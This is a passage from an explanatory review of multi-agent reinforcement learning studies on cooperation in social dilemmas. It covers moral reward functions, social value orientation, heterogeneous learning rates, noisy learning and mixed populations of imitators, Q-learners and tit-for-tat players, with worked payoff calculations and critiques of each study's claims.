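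The network that picks partners learns from the same reward, so it comes to rate recent defectors slightly above recent cooperators. (The figure of 0.125 is calculated from the paper's settings; Tennant and colleagues explain in words that picking a defector is the safest choice.) The incentive to pick defectors is much stronger at the start of training, when an agent that still defects half the time loses an average of 2.5 points per game with a cooperator, twenty times the later loss of 0.125. Anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents nearly always defect, which makes them the safest partners.

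The deontological agents then let these partners exploit them, even though the norm would have allowed them to retaliate. This is because their reward leaves out their own payoff, so neither being exploited nor retaliating changes that reward.

In an earlier study, *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), a deontological agent's response to a defector depended only on how the program broke ties. The study paired agents for 10,000 rounds without letting them choose partners, and each agent used a Q-learning table in which every entry began at 0. When a deontological agent's partner had just defected, the entries for both moves stayed at 0, because neither move earned a penalty and the best future value was also 0. In the reported results the agent always cooperated, and a selfish opponent exploited it in every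 run of the prisoner's dilemma. The later study replaced the table with a neural network, so exact ties are unlikely. There, the learned avoidance of defecting against cooperators may have carried over to defectors, because one network handles both cases.

The problem might disappear if the agent earned 5 points for cooperating with a recent cooperator, instead of losing 5 for defecting against one. It would then average 4.875 points per game with a cooperator and 0 with a defector, so it would have reason to look for cooperators. Nobody has tested this version here, but the malicious deontological agents come close to it. They gain points for defecting against a recent cooperator, and they did seek out cooperators to defect against. Where malicious agents were the majority, the deontological and kind agents became popular partners.

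### Who earned the most

Pro-social agents generally earned less game payoff than selfish and anti-social agents, and the deontological agents earned the least. The anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents did especially well in the population with a deontological majority, whose members kept choosing them.

This success gave the anti-utilitarian agent a large game payoff but an unusually low intrinsic reward, because its intrinsic reward rises as the total payoff of each game falls. Two defectors earn 2 between them, but a defector and a cooperator earn 4, so every deontological agent that picked the anti-utilitarian one doubled the total. The anti-utilitarian agent tended to pick the aggressive agent as a partner, but it couldn't refuse the others when they picked it.

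Popularity was a poor guide to cooperation in other populations too. When selfish agents were the majority, they picked the easily exploited deontological and kind agents, but they also picked the utilitarian and inequality agents fairly often, probably because these had learned to cooperate with defectors. Most other agents picked selfish partners about as often as they picked anyone else, so defecting did not reduce how often selfish agents were chosen to play.

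The worst-off player in a game earned about 1.5 points on average in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, and between 0.5 and 1.0 in most others. The population with an equality majority was among the better of these others because the equality agents exploited each other less.

### Do these rewards capture Kant or Aristotle?

Tennant and colleagues take the names of their agents from moral philosophy. They connect the utilitarian reward to Bentham, the deontological reward to Kant, and the equality and kindness rewards to Aristotle's account of the virtues.

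The fit is best for Bentham, who judged acts by the total happiness they produce, but the formula adds up only the payoffs of the two players in the current game. A utilitarian agent that cooperates with a habitual exploiter raises the total by 2 in that game, and its reward doesn't include losses to the exploiter's later victims.

Kant's theory is further from the deontological reward. Kant asked whether everyone could act on the principle behind an act, and he gave moral credit only for acts done out of duty. A shopkeeper who charges honest prices because it is good for business earns none. The deontological reward instead penalises breaking one particular social norm. An agent that seeks out defectors so that the norm will not apply has complied with it in the narrowest sense. If every agent chose partners on this principle, no agent would pick a cooperator on purpose, which is hard to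 reconcile with the norm's aim.

*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes a test for motive that does not rely on the agent's reward function. The test makes a moral behaviour increasingly disadvantageous to the agent and checks whether the agent keeps it up. It also includes morally neutral behaviours, since some agents ignore disadvantages in general. The deontological agents of Tennant and colleagues would keep cooperating however much payoff they lost. But their reward does not include payoff, so they would also ignore it in a task with no moral content. Their persistence is therefore not evidence of a moral motive under this test.

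Virtue ethics may be the hardest of the three theories to put in a formula. Stenseke (2022) explains in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* that it concerns an agent's character and gives a central place to practical wisdom, the judgement about particular cases that people acquire through experience. A reward of 5 for every act of cooperation doesn't depend on such judgement, so the kind agent cooperates with a friend and with a habitual exploiter alike. Stenseke built a more elaborate agent, in which neural networks represent separate virtues and learn from whether an action increased or decreased the agent's "eudaimonia", the Greek term for flourishing. These agents learned to deal with cooperation problems in a simulated tragedy of the commons. However, the designer still faces the hard question of what counts as flourishing, because the reward depends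 on it.

Aristotle's virtues are also meant to work together. Tennant and colleagues tried this in their two-agent study with an agent whose reward was half equality and half kindness, but it behaved almost exactly like a purely kind agent. The payoffs show why. They were 3, 1, 4 and 2 in that study, so a one-sided defection, which pays 4 and 1, has an equality score of 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. With kindness scaled to a maximum of 1 and a weight β on equality, the agent's rewards are:

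| Agent's own move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 1 − 0.6β |
| Defect | 0.4β | β |

Against a cooperator, cooperating always earns more. Against a defector, defecting earns more only if β exceeds 0.625. At equal weights the agent therefore cooperates with everyone, and its concern for equality never changes a decision. The experiments agree with this, since only a high weight on equality made the mixed agent more defensive. (In language models, *MoralReason* (2025) likewise found virtue the hardest target, as training shifted a model towards utilitarian and deontological choices but not towards virtue-based ones.)

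Tennant and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their agents implement "very simplified forms of ethical systems", but they defend the simplification as a starting point. Philosophers and engineers disagree about which morality to build into machines, and several kinds may end up interacting, so it is useful to find out early which combinations produce exploitation. The simplicity also makes the results easy to check. One can trace the deontological agents' odd choice of partners to a single line of the reward, which would be much harder with a richer theory of duty. The result shows that a penalty-only rule can make agents avoid the situations it covers. Because it depends on that line, it doesn't show that Kantian agents would be easy to exploit.

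### Agents that differ in how much they value others

The nine rewards differ in kind. In a separate line of work, agents share one formula and differ only in a single number, their Social Value Orientation. Social psychologists use this term for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward. They first express the current division as an angle,

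θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

and then subtract a penalty for missing the agent's target angle:

total reward = own reward − w · |target angle − θ|

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the average of the others, and 90° if it gets nothing. An agent with a target of 75° aims for the others to receive, on average, about 3.7 times as much as it does. The weight w sets how strongly the target counts. Unlike the moral agents of Tennant and colleagues, these agents still seek reward for themselves, so they prefer equal wealth to equal poverty. An agent with a target of 0° is not purely selfish, because the formula gives it a small penalty whenever others earn anything.

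McKee and colleagues used two game worlds in which five agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back only if others remain nearby, and a patch never recovers once its last apple is gone. An agent cooperates by leaving the last apple alone. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents keep a nearby river free of pollution, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river. In both games, an agent can also fine another agent 50 points, losing 1 point itself. The agents used neural networks and learned by a policy-gradient method. The program drew new groups of five from populations of 30.

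McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations per game, in which every agent had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations per game, each with an average target between 15° and 75° and a modest standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. In the main results below, equality runs from 0, where one agent receives everything, to 1, where all receive the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
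|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists at 90° earned a lot in total, but their earnings were very unequal. Some agents had to collect the apples even though every agent wanted the others to have them, so most specialised in supporting the group and a few specialised in collecting. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of test games, describes a related problem when all agents receive one common reward. An agent then finds it hard to tell which of its actions helped, and it can benefit from the others' work without doing any. In extreme cases the agents may collect no apples.

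The mixed populations around 75° avoided most of this. In Cleanup, they earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists, and their equality score was more than twice as high. Because total reward can hide inequality, McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's reward. In HarvestPatch, it was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 and 4.2, respectively.

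McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but their comparison does not isolate its effect. They did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differ from every uniform one in both the average and the spread of generosity. A uniform population at 75° might have done just as well, because its agents would want some apples for themselves and would not need specialists to collect them.

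The only average target that mixed and uniform populations share is 45°, and there the advantage of mixed populations nearly vanishes. In HarvestPatch the mixed populations earned 764 and the uniform ones 666, but the standard deviation of the mixed results was 236, larger than that difference. In Cleanup both earned almost nothing, and the mixed populations were less equal. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets slightly raised the median reward in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but the effect was not statistically significant in Cleanup. The data therefore support high average generosity, short of complete self-denial, much more strongly than they support variety itself.

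In a mixed population with targets around 75°, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from the others, which protected the patches from overharvesting. In Cleanup they removed more pollution and tended to start cleaning while there were still apples to collect. Later researchers have varied other preferences in similar games. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism with fairness, and reports that altruism led agents to contribute to the public good while fairness led them to behave alike. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026), the agents differ in which parts of their social network they care about, and these preferences changed how aggressive they were in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Cleanup.

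### Whether varied partners make agents adaptable

McKee and colleagues describe the agents from mixed populations as more general, but they judge this by the median reward within the training population. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) tested generalisation more directly, with partners the agents had never met.

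They used a simpler formula for Social Value Orientation:

total reward = own reward · cos θ + average reward of the others · sin θ

Here θ is the agent's fixed orientation. At 0° the agent counts only its own reward, at 45° it weighs both equally, and at 90° it counts only the others'. A negative angle makes the agent spiteful, since it then loses when others gain. Madhushani and colleagues trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° on three two-player games in which agents gather "cooperate" and "defect" tokens on a map before they interact. The proportion of tokens decides how cooperative each move is. The payoffs came from the prisoner's dilemma and two related games:

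- In the stag hunt, cooperating is best if the partner cooperates and defecting is best if the partner defects.
- In chicken, the best move is the opposite of the partner's.

In a fourth game, five players ate mushrooms that benefited the eater, the whole group or only the other players. Another kind slightly reduced the eater's reward and destroyed some of the mushrooms that were good to eat. Madhushani and colleagues added an agent at 90° for this game.

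In all four games, agents with different orientations learned clearly different behaviour, while selfish agents trained together learned much the same behaviour. Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents, trained a new selfish agent against them, and tested it on unfamiliar partners. In the two-player games, these partners included constant cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat players, and players that permanently stop cooperating after one or two defections.

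The approach worked best in the stag hunt. Selfish training partners all learned to defect there, so a newcomer trained with them learned to defect against everybody. A newcomer trained with the varied agents also met cooperators, and learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The gain in score was small: it scored 0.876 on the tests, compared with 0.856 for the newcomer trained with selfish partners, where the best agent in each test gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

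In the prisoner's dilemma, the varied partners did not help, and the newcomer learned to defect against all of them. Madhushani and colleagues attribute this to the partners' fixed habits. Each partner either always cooperated or always defected, regardless of what the newcomer did, and defecting is the best reply to both. A newcomer that has learned to defect does badly against a tit-for-tat player.

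The formula suggests why the partners developed such habits. With this game's payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ for cooperating and 5 cos θ for defecting. Cooperating is better if tan θ exceeds 2/3, which means an orientation above about 34°. Facing a defector, the agent gets 5 sin θ for cooperating and cos θ + sin θ for defecting, so cooperating is better above about 14°. In a single encounter, agents at 60° and 75° should therefore cooperate with everyone, and agents at −15° and 0° should defect against everyone. Between 14° and 34°, an agent does best to cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. No orientation makes it best to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors in a single encounter, so varying the orientation produces generous and selfish partners but hardly any that reciprocate.

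The other scores were also mixed. The newcomer trained with varied partners scored 0.738 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.696 in chicken, while the one trained with selfish partners scored higher, with 0.777 and 0.745. Madhushani and colleagues found the difference in the prisoner's dilemma puzzling, since both newcomers defected against everyone. In the mushroom game the two scored about the same, 0.619 and 0.612. Adding earlier, less skilled versions of the training partners raised these scores to 0.764 and 0.846, so variety in skill helped considerably more than variety in reward in that game.

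## Selfish agents that learn at different speeds

Agents with the same reward can still differ in how fast they learn. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 policy-gradient learners that sought only their own game payoff. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in almost complete defection. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 but still averaged 0.2, the population came close to generous tit-for-tat and earned nearly the highest payoff possible.

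The agents play the repeated donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Each strategy consists of a reciprocity p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and a forgiveness q, the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. Both start at random and must stay between 0.001 and 0.999, so there is always a small chance of error. At every learning step, each agent plays an endlessly repeated game against every member of the population and calculates exactly how a small change in p or q would affect its average payoff. All agents then update their strategies simultaneously, each moving in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest, at its own fixed learning rate. After the random start, the process is deterministic.

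### When it pays to cooperate more

Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which players 1 and 2 cooperate in the long run. Player 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and p₂ after an act of cooperation, so

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁, where r₂ = p₂ − q₂

The same relation holds for player 1 with the numbers swapped. Solving the two equations and inserting the results into player 1's payoff, bx₂ − cx₁, gives

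payoff = [b(q₂ + r₂q₁) − c(q₁ + r₁q₂)] / (1 − r₁r₂)

The equation for x₂ also explains the c/b threshold. If player 1 cooperates in 10 more rounds out of every 1,000, player 2 cooperates in 10r₂ more. For each extra act of cooperation, player 1 therefore loses c and gets back br₂, so it gains overall only if r₂ is greater than c/b. Player 1's own strategy affects the size of its overall gain or loss, but not whether it gains or loses.

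With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. A co-player with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 has a difference of 0.8, so cooperating earns more than defecting. An agent that always cooperates with it earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 per round, and one that always defects earns 0.1. A co-player with p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 has a difference of only 0.2. Against it, always cooperating earns 0.1 and always defecting earns 0.4. Both co-players cooperate half the time with an agent that cooperates half the time, but only the first responds strongly enough to the agent's choices to make cooperation worthwhile.

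The formula gives these values for four familiar strategies:

| Strategy | p | q | p − q | Payoff if everyone uses it | Gain from each extra act of cooperation towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005 | −0.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.498 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 0.999 | 0.499 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.4995 | −0.5 |

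Members of a tit-for-tat population have the strongest reason to cooperate, but errors and retaliation halve their payoff. A population of unconditional cooperators earns slightly more than any other, but each member would gain by defecting. Generous tit-for-tat, with q = 0.499, is as forgiving as a strategy can be before defecting against it becomes profitable.

### How slow learners preserve reciprocity

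Few of the random starting strategies exceed the threshold of 0.5, so every agent playing against the whole population gains by lowering both p and q. In the first step, an agent with a learning rate of 0.2 lowers each by at least 0.03, unless it reaches the minimum first. An agent with the same strategy and a rate of 0.01 lowers them by a twentieth as much.

The fast learners soon lose their forgiveness, and many become always-defectors, while the slow learners have barely changed. An agent uses p only after its partner has cooperated, so p has very little effect on a slow learner's payoff when its partners almost never cooperate. Forgiving them, however, lowers its payoff by c nearly every time. In a population of only always-defectors, q would fall 999 times as fast as p. A slow learner that started with high reciprocity therefore loses its forgiveness but keeps most of its reciprocity,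 and ends up close to tit-for-tat. When agents share a learning rate of 0.2, they all lose reciprocity during the early decline, and none keeps as much as this slow learner does.

This effect depends on agents learning at different speeds, not just on some learning slowly. If every agent had a learning rate of 0.01, the population would follow nearly the same path as at 0.2 but take about twenty times as many steps. Slow learners keep reciprocating only if others have already started defecting.

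Eventually every agent's forgiveness reaches the minimum, a stage that Wolfe and Plotkin call the transient unforgiving state. When it reaches this stage, the population with mixed learning rates has lower average reciprocity than the uniform population and more agents that always defect. But the few most reciprocal agents matter most, and those in the mixed population are more reciprocal than any in the uniform population.

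The payoff formula explains why. At this stage, a partner's effect on the direction in which an agent's reciprocity moves is proportional to

(br₂ − c)(1 + r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)²

The denominator becomes very small when both agents are highly reciprocal, because each act of cooperation between them sets off a long run of further cooperation. For an agent with r₁ = 0.9, a partner with r₂ = 0.9 contributes 21.1 and an always-defector contributes −0.5, so one such partner outweighs 42 defectors. Between two agents at 0.6, the contribution is only 0.39, which is too small to outweigh one defector. For an always-defector, a partner at 0.9 contributes only 0.76, so in a population of just these two types, it would become more reciprocal once such partners made up about 40%. A small group of very reciprocal agents can therefore keep raising its reciprocity while everyone else still defects.

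Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates partway through to test whether the outcome was already decided at this point. When they gave the mixed population equal rates as soon as it entered the unforgiving state, it still reached generous tit-for-tat, provided the new rates were low enough. When they gave the uniform population a spread of rates at the same stage, it still reliably ended in defection. The spread of learning rates therefore matters mainly during the initial collapse, when it determines how much reciprocity survives.

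By step 4,500 of the main simulation, many agents in the mixed population were close to tit-for-tat. They now had enough reciprocal partners to benefit from forgiveness too, so they began to raise q while the always-defectors had not yet changed strategy. The other agents followed in order of learning rate, fastest first. By step 5,800, every agent had p at its maximum, and forgiveness (q) averaged 0.41.

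### The approach to generous tit-for-tat, and recovery from disturbances

As average forgiveness neared 0.5, exploitation became profitable again. Some of the most forgiving agents lowered their reciprocity. Most of the others responded by becoming less forgiving, and nearly all the exploiters then raised their reciprocity again. When the main simulation stopped at step 25,000, one of the 2,500 agents still had a reciprocity of only 0.68.

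To estimate what would happen later, Wolfe and Plotkin took a weighted sample of 125 agents, including the stray one, multiplied their learning rates by 100 and ran 10 billion more updates. The stray agent returned almost completely, and the others' forgiveness settled close to 0.499. The population kept moving closer to generous tit-for-tat but didn't exactly reach it.

Every strategy earns the same against a generous tit-for-tat player, so no one in a population of such players gains by changing strategy. But if they all become slightly more forgiving, p − q drops below 0.5 and none of them benefits from cooperating any longer. In a test with 250 agents, raising everyone's forgiveness by one millionth sent a uniform population back to the unforgiving state and then to defection. The same disturbance destabilised a population with mixed learning rates, but that population recovered, again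 because its slow learners kept their reciprocity while the others lost theirs.

Wolfe and Plotkin then ran 500 populations of 250 agents with equal learning rates and another 500 with mixed rates. They disturbed each population slightly, moving a random share of its agents, between 1% and 100%, away from generous tit-for-tat by up to 0.01 in random directions. No agent returned to maximum reciprocity in any run with equal rates, while every agent did in every run with mixed rates.

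### What the theorems leave unproved

The paper's first main theorem concerns a population in the unforgiving state. It gives a condition under which there is so little reciprocity that every agent is certain to become an always-defector. It also shows that if an always-defector would gain by becoming more reciprocal, so would every other agent, and all of them reach tit-for-tat. The proof for tit-for-tat assumes that forgiveness stays at its minimum, but in the full model agents start to forgive once their partners are reciprocal enough.

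Neither simulated population met either of the theorem's conditions when it entered the unforgiving state. The uniform population met the condition for defection by step 1,900, and from then on the theorem guarantees that it ends in defection. The mixed population began to forgive before it met the condition for tit-for-tat, so the theorem does not cover its success in reaching cooperation.

The second theorem deals with populations in which every agent has maximum reciprocity. The only such population in which no agent would gain by changing its forgiveness is one made up entirely of generous tit-for-tat players. Less forgiving agents gain more from highly reciprocal partners, so if two agents differ in forgiveness, at least one of them would gain by changing it. The theorem doesn't prove that a population will reach this state, or return to it after a disturbance.

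Another theorem in the supplement shows that equal learners cannot recover if they all move to the same strategy with p − q below c/b and their learning rate is not too high. The theorem does not cover agents that move in different directions, as they did in the 500 runs. No theorem shows that a spread of learning rates produces or restores cooperation, so the paper's main claim depends on simulation.

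### Group size and the price of cooperation

The main simulation used a b/c ratio of 2. A higher ratio favours cooperation because it lowers the threshold. At b/c = 4, an agent does better by cooperating with any partner whose p − q exceeds 0.25. About 28% of random strategies meet that condition, compared with 12.5% that meet the stricter one at a ratio of 2.

Wolfe and Plotkin varied this ratio and the spread of learning rates in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with 25 starting populations for each group size. A wider spread allowed cooperation at lower ratios, but at some ratios no spread was enough, not even when half the agents had a learning rate of 0.01 and half had a rate of 0.39.

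Populations of 10 agents with the same settings often had different outcomes. With 1,000 agents, nearly all populations with the same settings had the same outcome, either cooperation or defection. This fits the explanation based on surviving reciprocity, since a population of 10 may or may not include a slow learner that starts with high reciprocity, whereas a population of 1,000 almost certainly includes several.

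### Randomness can do the same job

Agents that learn at the same rate can also reach cooperation if their learning is noisy. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a small random change to every update in such a population, reciprocity rose to nearly 1 and forgiveness settled near the generous tit-for-tat value. This happened when the random changes had a standard deviation of either 0.01 or 0.05, although strategies varied more at 0.05. Noise probably helps by creating new differences between agents, whereas slow learners preserve differences that existed from the start. Noise plays a similar role under partner choice, where cooperation can grow only if agents differ enough.

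This result makes the main finding less important in practice. Real learners estimate their gradients from a limited number of games, so their updates are already noisy, and equal learning rates may be less harmful than in the noise-free model. Wolfe and Plotkin say they do not know how sampling only some opponents would affect the outcome.

In their tests, cooperation still collapsed in most isolated pairs when the learners were noisy. Of 1,000 such pairs, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240, and the rest stayed near full cooperation. However, noise was much weaker in the pairs than in the populations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

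*Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) had already found that changing partners can make agents that learn at the same speed cooperate. It modelled 1,000 policy-gradient learners with a learning rate of 0.001 and payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. At each step, two agents played an average of about 10,000 rounds, and each then adjusted its strategy to that partner alone. In fixed pairs, the average payoff fell to nearly 1, the payoff for mutual defection. When the agents got a new random partner at every step, it fell at first but eventually rose to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. A simpler version of the model went through stages much like those in the later study: most agents moved towards defection, a minority remained reciprocal, and the others then became cooperative and somewhat forgiving.

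Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the earlier success to these brief, random encounters. That can't be the whole explanation, because the payoff still rose almost to 3 in an infinite population that McAvoy and colleagues also analysed. Learning rates there were equal, and each strategy changed according to an average over all possible partners, so chance encounters played no part.

Other differences between the two models might explain why equal learners cooperate in one and defect in the other. The payoffs are different, and McAvoy and colleagues usually drew starting probabilities that were often close to 0 or 1. Each strategy has two probabilities, and this draw puts both within 0.1 of tit-for-tat for about 4% of agents, compared with 1% under Wolfe and Plotkin's uniform draw. A uniform draw still led to cooperation in McAvoy and colleagues' model, but it took about ten times as many steps.

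The models also treat agents at the lower limit differently. In the earlier model, an encounter that would push a probability below 0 leaves it unchanged. Wolfe and Plotkin first average the effects of all partners, so defectors can cancel out the influence of reciprocal partners. Neither study varied these details one at a time, so it is unclear why their outcomes differ.

Random partners also have limits. McAvoy and colleagues point out that a population in which everyone always defects would never stop defecting, however often partners change. They also tested the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players do best by settling on different roles. Fixed pairs soon came close to the best average payoff, but agents with changing partners struggled because they had no lasting partner to settle roles with.

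Noise can even help a single pair of agents cooperate, if they are a different kind of learner. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two agents that used a close relative of Q-learning and remembered both players' last moves. They first removed the noise by updating each agent with exact average rewards instead of the results of individual games. Even with the best settings, only 40% to 50% of random starting points led to lasting cooperation. When the agents estimated these averages from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, the share rose to over 80%. Both agents had the same learning rate, so the increase did not come from a difference in speed.

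The cooperative strategy here was win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-tat is not stable for these learners. Besides win-stay, lose-shift, the stable strategies were to always defect and to cooperate only after mutual cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesise that noise moves agents out of those two strategies more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift, but they did not analyse the noise mathematically. Win-stay, lose-shift could not have appeared in Wolfe and Plotkin's model, because it depends on the agent's own last move as well as its partner's.

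Noisy learning can also be slow. Agents that updated after every round needed around a million rounds to reach high cooperation, while those that learned from batches needed around 100,000. Agents cooperated little if they made random exploratory moves too often, and learned slowly if they made them too rarely.

### Whether slow or noisy learners would survive

Wolfe and Plotkin fix each agent's learning rate for life. If agents that earned more also became more common, the useful mixture of learning rates might disappear. Early in the simulation, a slow learner might still have p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 while nearly everyone else defects. It would cooperate about half the time and lose 0.25 per round, while the defectors around it lost almost nothing. Selection at that stage would remove the slow learners that later make cooperation possible. Selection based on lifetime earnings might be less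 harsh, because all agents do well once the population cooperates.

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied a similar question about noise. In their model, two players repeatedly reconsider their moves in a one-shot game. A player compares its current payoff with what the other move would have earned, and switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gain from switching))

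The player's sensitivity β determines how noisy its learning is. At β = 0 it switches with probability 1/2, and at a high β it almost always takes the better move.

In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the formula gives a player with β = 2 a 12% chance of cooperating and one with β = 5 only a 0.7% chance, whatever the other player does. When the two meet, the more sensitive player earns about 0.35 per round and the less sensitive one loses about 0.10. Couto and colleagues found the same pattern in most prisoner's dilemmas. When they let sensitivity evolve by having higher earners leave more offspring, it kept rising, and both cooperation and average payoffs fell. The exceptions were games in which defecting against a cooperator brings only a small gain.

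Noise survived more often in other games. In many versions of the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as chicken, the noisier player can do better because it more often abandons an outcome that favours the other player, who then adapts. In the main example, sensitivity settled at about 5.6. In some stag hunts, the population split into a group that chose almost at random and another that responded closely to its partners.

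These results do not show what would happen to Wolfe and Plotkin's slow learners, because an insensitive player makes more mistakes, whereas a slow learner moves in the right direction in smaller steps. The main results also come from one-shot games, in which nobody can reciprocate. When Couto and colleagues let players choose between always defecting and tit-for-tat in a repeated game, sensitivity could rise without limit, settle at a finite value or split the population, depending on how much the players valued the future.

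### How far the result reaches

Wolfe and Plotkin's agents are unrealistically well informed. To calculate its exact gradient, an agent has to know how its payoff would change against each of the other 2,499. It also plays all of them before every update, so even a few reciprocal agents influence the whole population. In a sparse network, a slow learner might meet only defectors and lose its reciprocity, or it might belong to a small cluster in which cooperation survives more easily. The model doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

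Its strategies also remember only the other player's last move. Agents that also remember their own last move could use the "win-stay, lose-shift" strategy or extortionate strategies, which are designed to give one player a larger share of the gains from cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin note that such strategies might change what happens in the unforgiving state.

The study is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it, although the code and data are public. A useful next test would give the agents noisy gradient estimates and compare equal with mixed learning rates at the same noise level. If agents with equal learning rates also cooperated, a spread of learning rates would matter much less in practice.

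## Populations that mix different learning rules

Wolfe and Plotkin's agents all followed one learning rule and differed only in how fast they learned. Agents with different rules can draw opposite lessons from the same round. After losing to a defector, an imitator may start to defect because the defector did well, while a Q-learner may keep cooperating because cooperation has brought it higher rewards over many rounds.

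Imitators usually follow the Fermi rule. Agent i picks a random neighbour j and copies its move with probability

1 / (1 + e^((payoff of i − payoff of j) / K))

where K sets how noisy the choice is. With K = 0.1, an agent copies a neighbour that earned 0.2 more than it did with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88, and a neighbour that earned 0.2 less with probability 0.12.

Zheng and colleagues used this rule and this K for the imitators in their 2024 public goods study. Cooperation appeared among the imitators at a gain factor r of about 4.59, compared with 3.29 among Q-learners. Five players share the pool, so a contributor loses 0.08 of each unit paid in at the imitators' threshold and 0.34 at the Q-learners' threshold. Update timing does not explain the gap, because the Q-learners all updated at the same moment and imitators that did the same needed an even higher factor of about 4.80.

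Clusters protect contributors among imitators, but Q-learners contributed without them. When everyone around a learner defects, it earns nothing by defecting too, and contributing sometimes moves its neighbourhood into a better state. A learner that values future rewards therefore continues to contribute occasionally.

### Learners with tit-for-tat neighbours

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, mixed Q-learners with tit-for-tat players on a 100 × 100 lattice. Each agent played the prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbours and made the same move against all of them. The payoffs were equivalent to a donation game with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, a b/c ratio of 11, which strongly favours cooperation. A Q-learner observed its own last move and how many of its neighbours had cooperated. A tit-for-tat player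 copied the last move of one neighbour, picked at random each round, so when it copied a defection it also defected against its other three neighbours, even if they had cooperated.

A population of only Q-learners cooperated in 29% of moves. A population of only tit-for-tat players stayed at about 50%, where it started, because these players copy moves without considering payoffs and so favour neither move. When half the agents were permanently Q-learners and the other half permanently tit-for-tat players, cooperation reached 86%. It rose further with the share of tit-for-tat players and was almost complete when they made up more than 80% but not all of the population. Tit-for-tat players cooperated slightly more than Q-learners, and the gap was clearest when Q-learners were the majority.

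A rough calculation shows why the learners changed their behaviour. A learner that cooperates with its four neighbours gives up 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Each tit-for-tat neighbour has a 1/4 chance of copying that move in the next round, and the learner receives 1.1 if it does. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is 0.25 × 1.1 × 0.9, or about 0.25, from one tit-for-tat neighbour and about 0.50 from two. A learner with at least two tit-for-tat neighbours should therefore gain from cooperating. Sheng and colleagues found the same threshold when they grouped the learners by their neighbours. Learners with two or more tit-for-tat neighbours preferred on average to cooperate in every situation, and those with none preferred to defect in every situation.

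The boundary also explains why the share of tit-for-tat players matters. If they are placed at random and make up 25% of the population, 74% of learners have fewer than two of them as neighbours. This falls to 31% of learners when the share is 50%, and to 5% when it is 75%. Neighbouring learners continued to defect against each other despite the cooperation around them.

The learners also changed how the tit-for-tat players behaved. A learner whose neighbours all play tit-for-tat cooperates except for rare random moves. Its neighbours sometimes copy it, their neighbours copy them, and no agent consistently favours defection. This is why a very small number of learners, which Sheng and colleagues call catalysts, could move a tit-for-tat population from 50% to almost full cooperation.

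This works only when b/c is high. By the same calculation, a learner with k tit-for-tat neighbours gains from cooperating if b/c exceeds 16/(0.9k), which is 8.9 for two such neighbours and 4.4 for four. At the ratio of 3 that Tennant and colleagues used, even four would not be enough. These thresholds are approximate because the calculation leaves out later rounds and the replies of other learners, but Sheng and colleagues also found that cooperation declined as its cost rose.

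### Learners with neighbours that demand cooperation first

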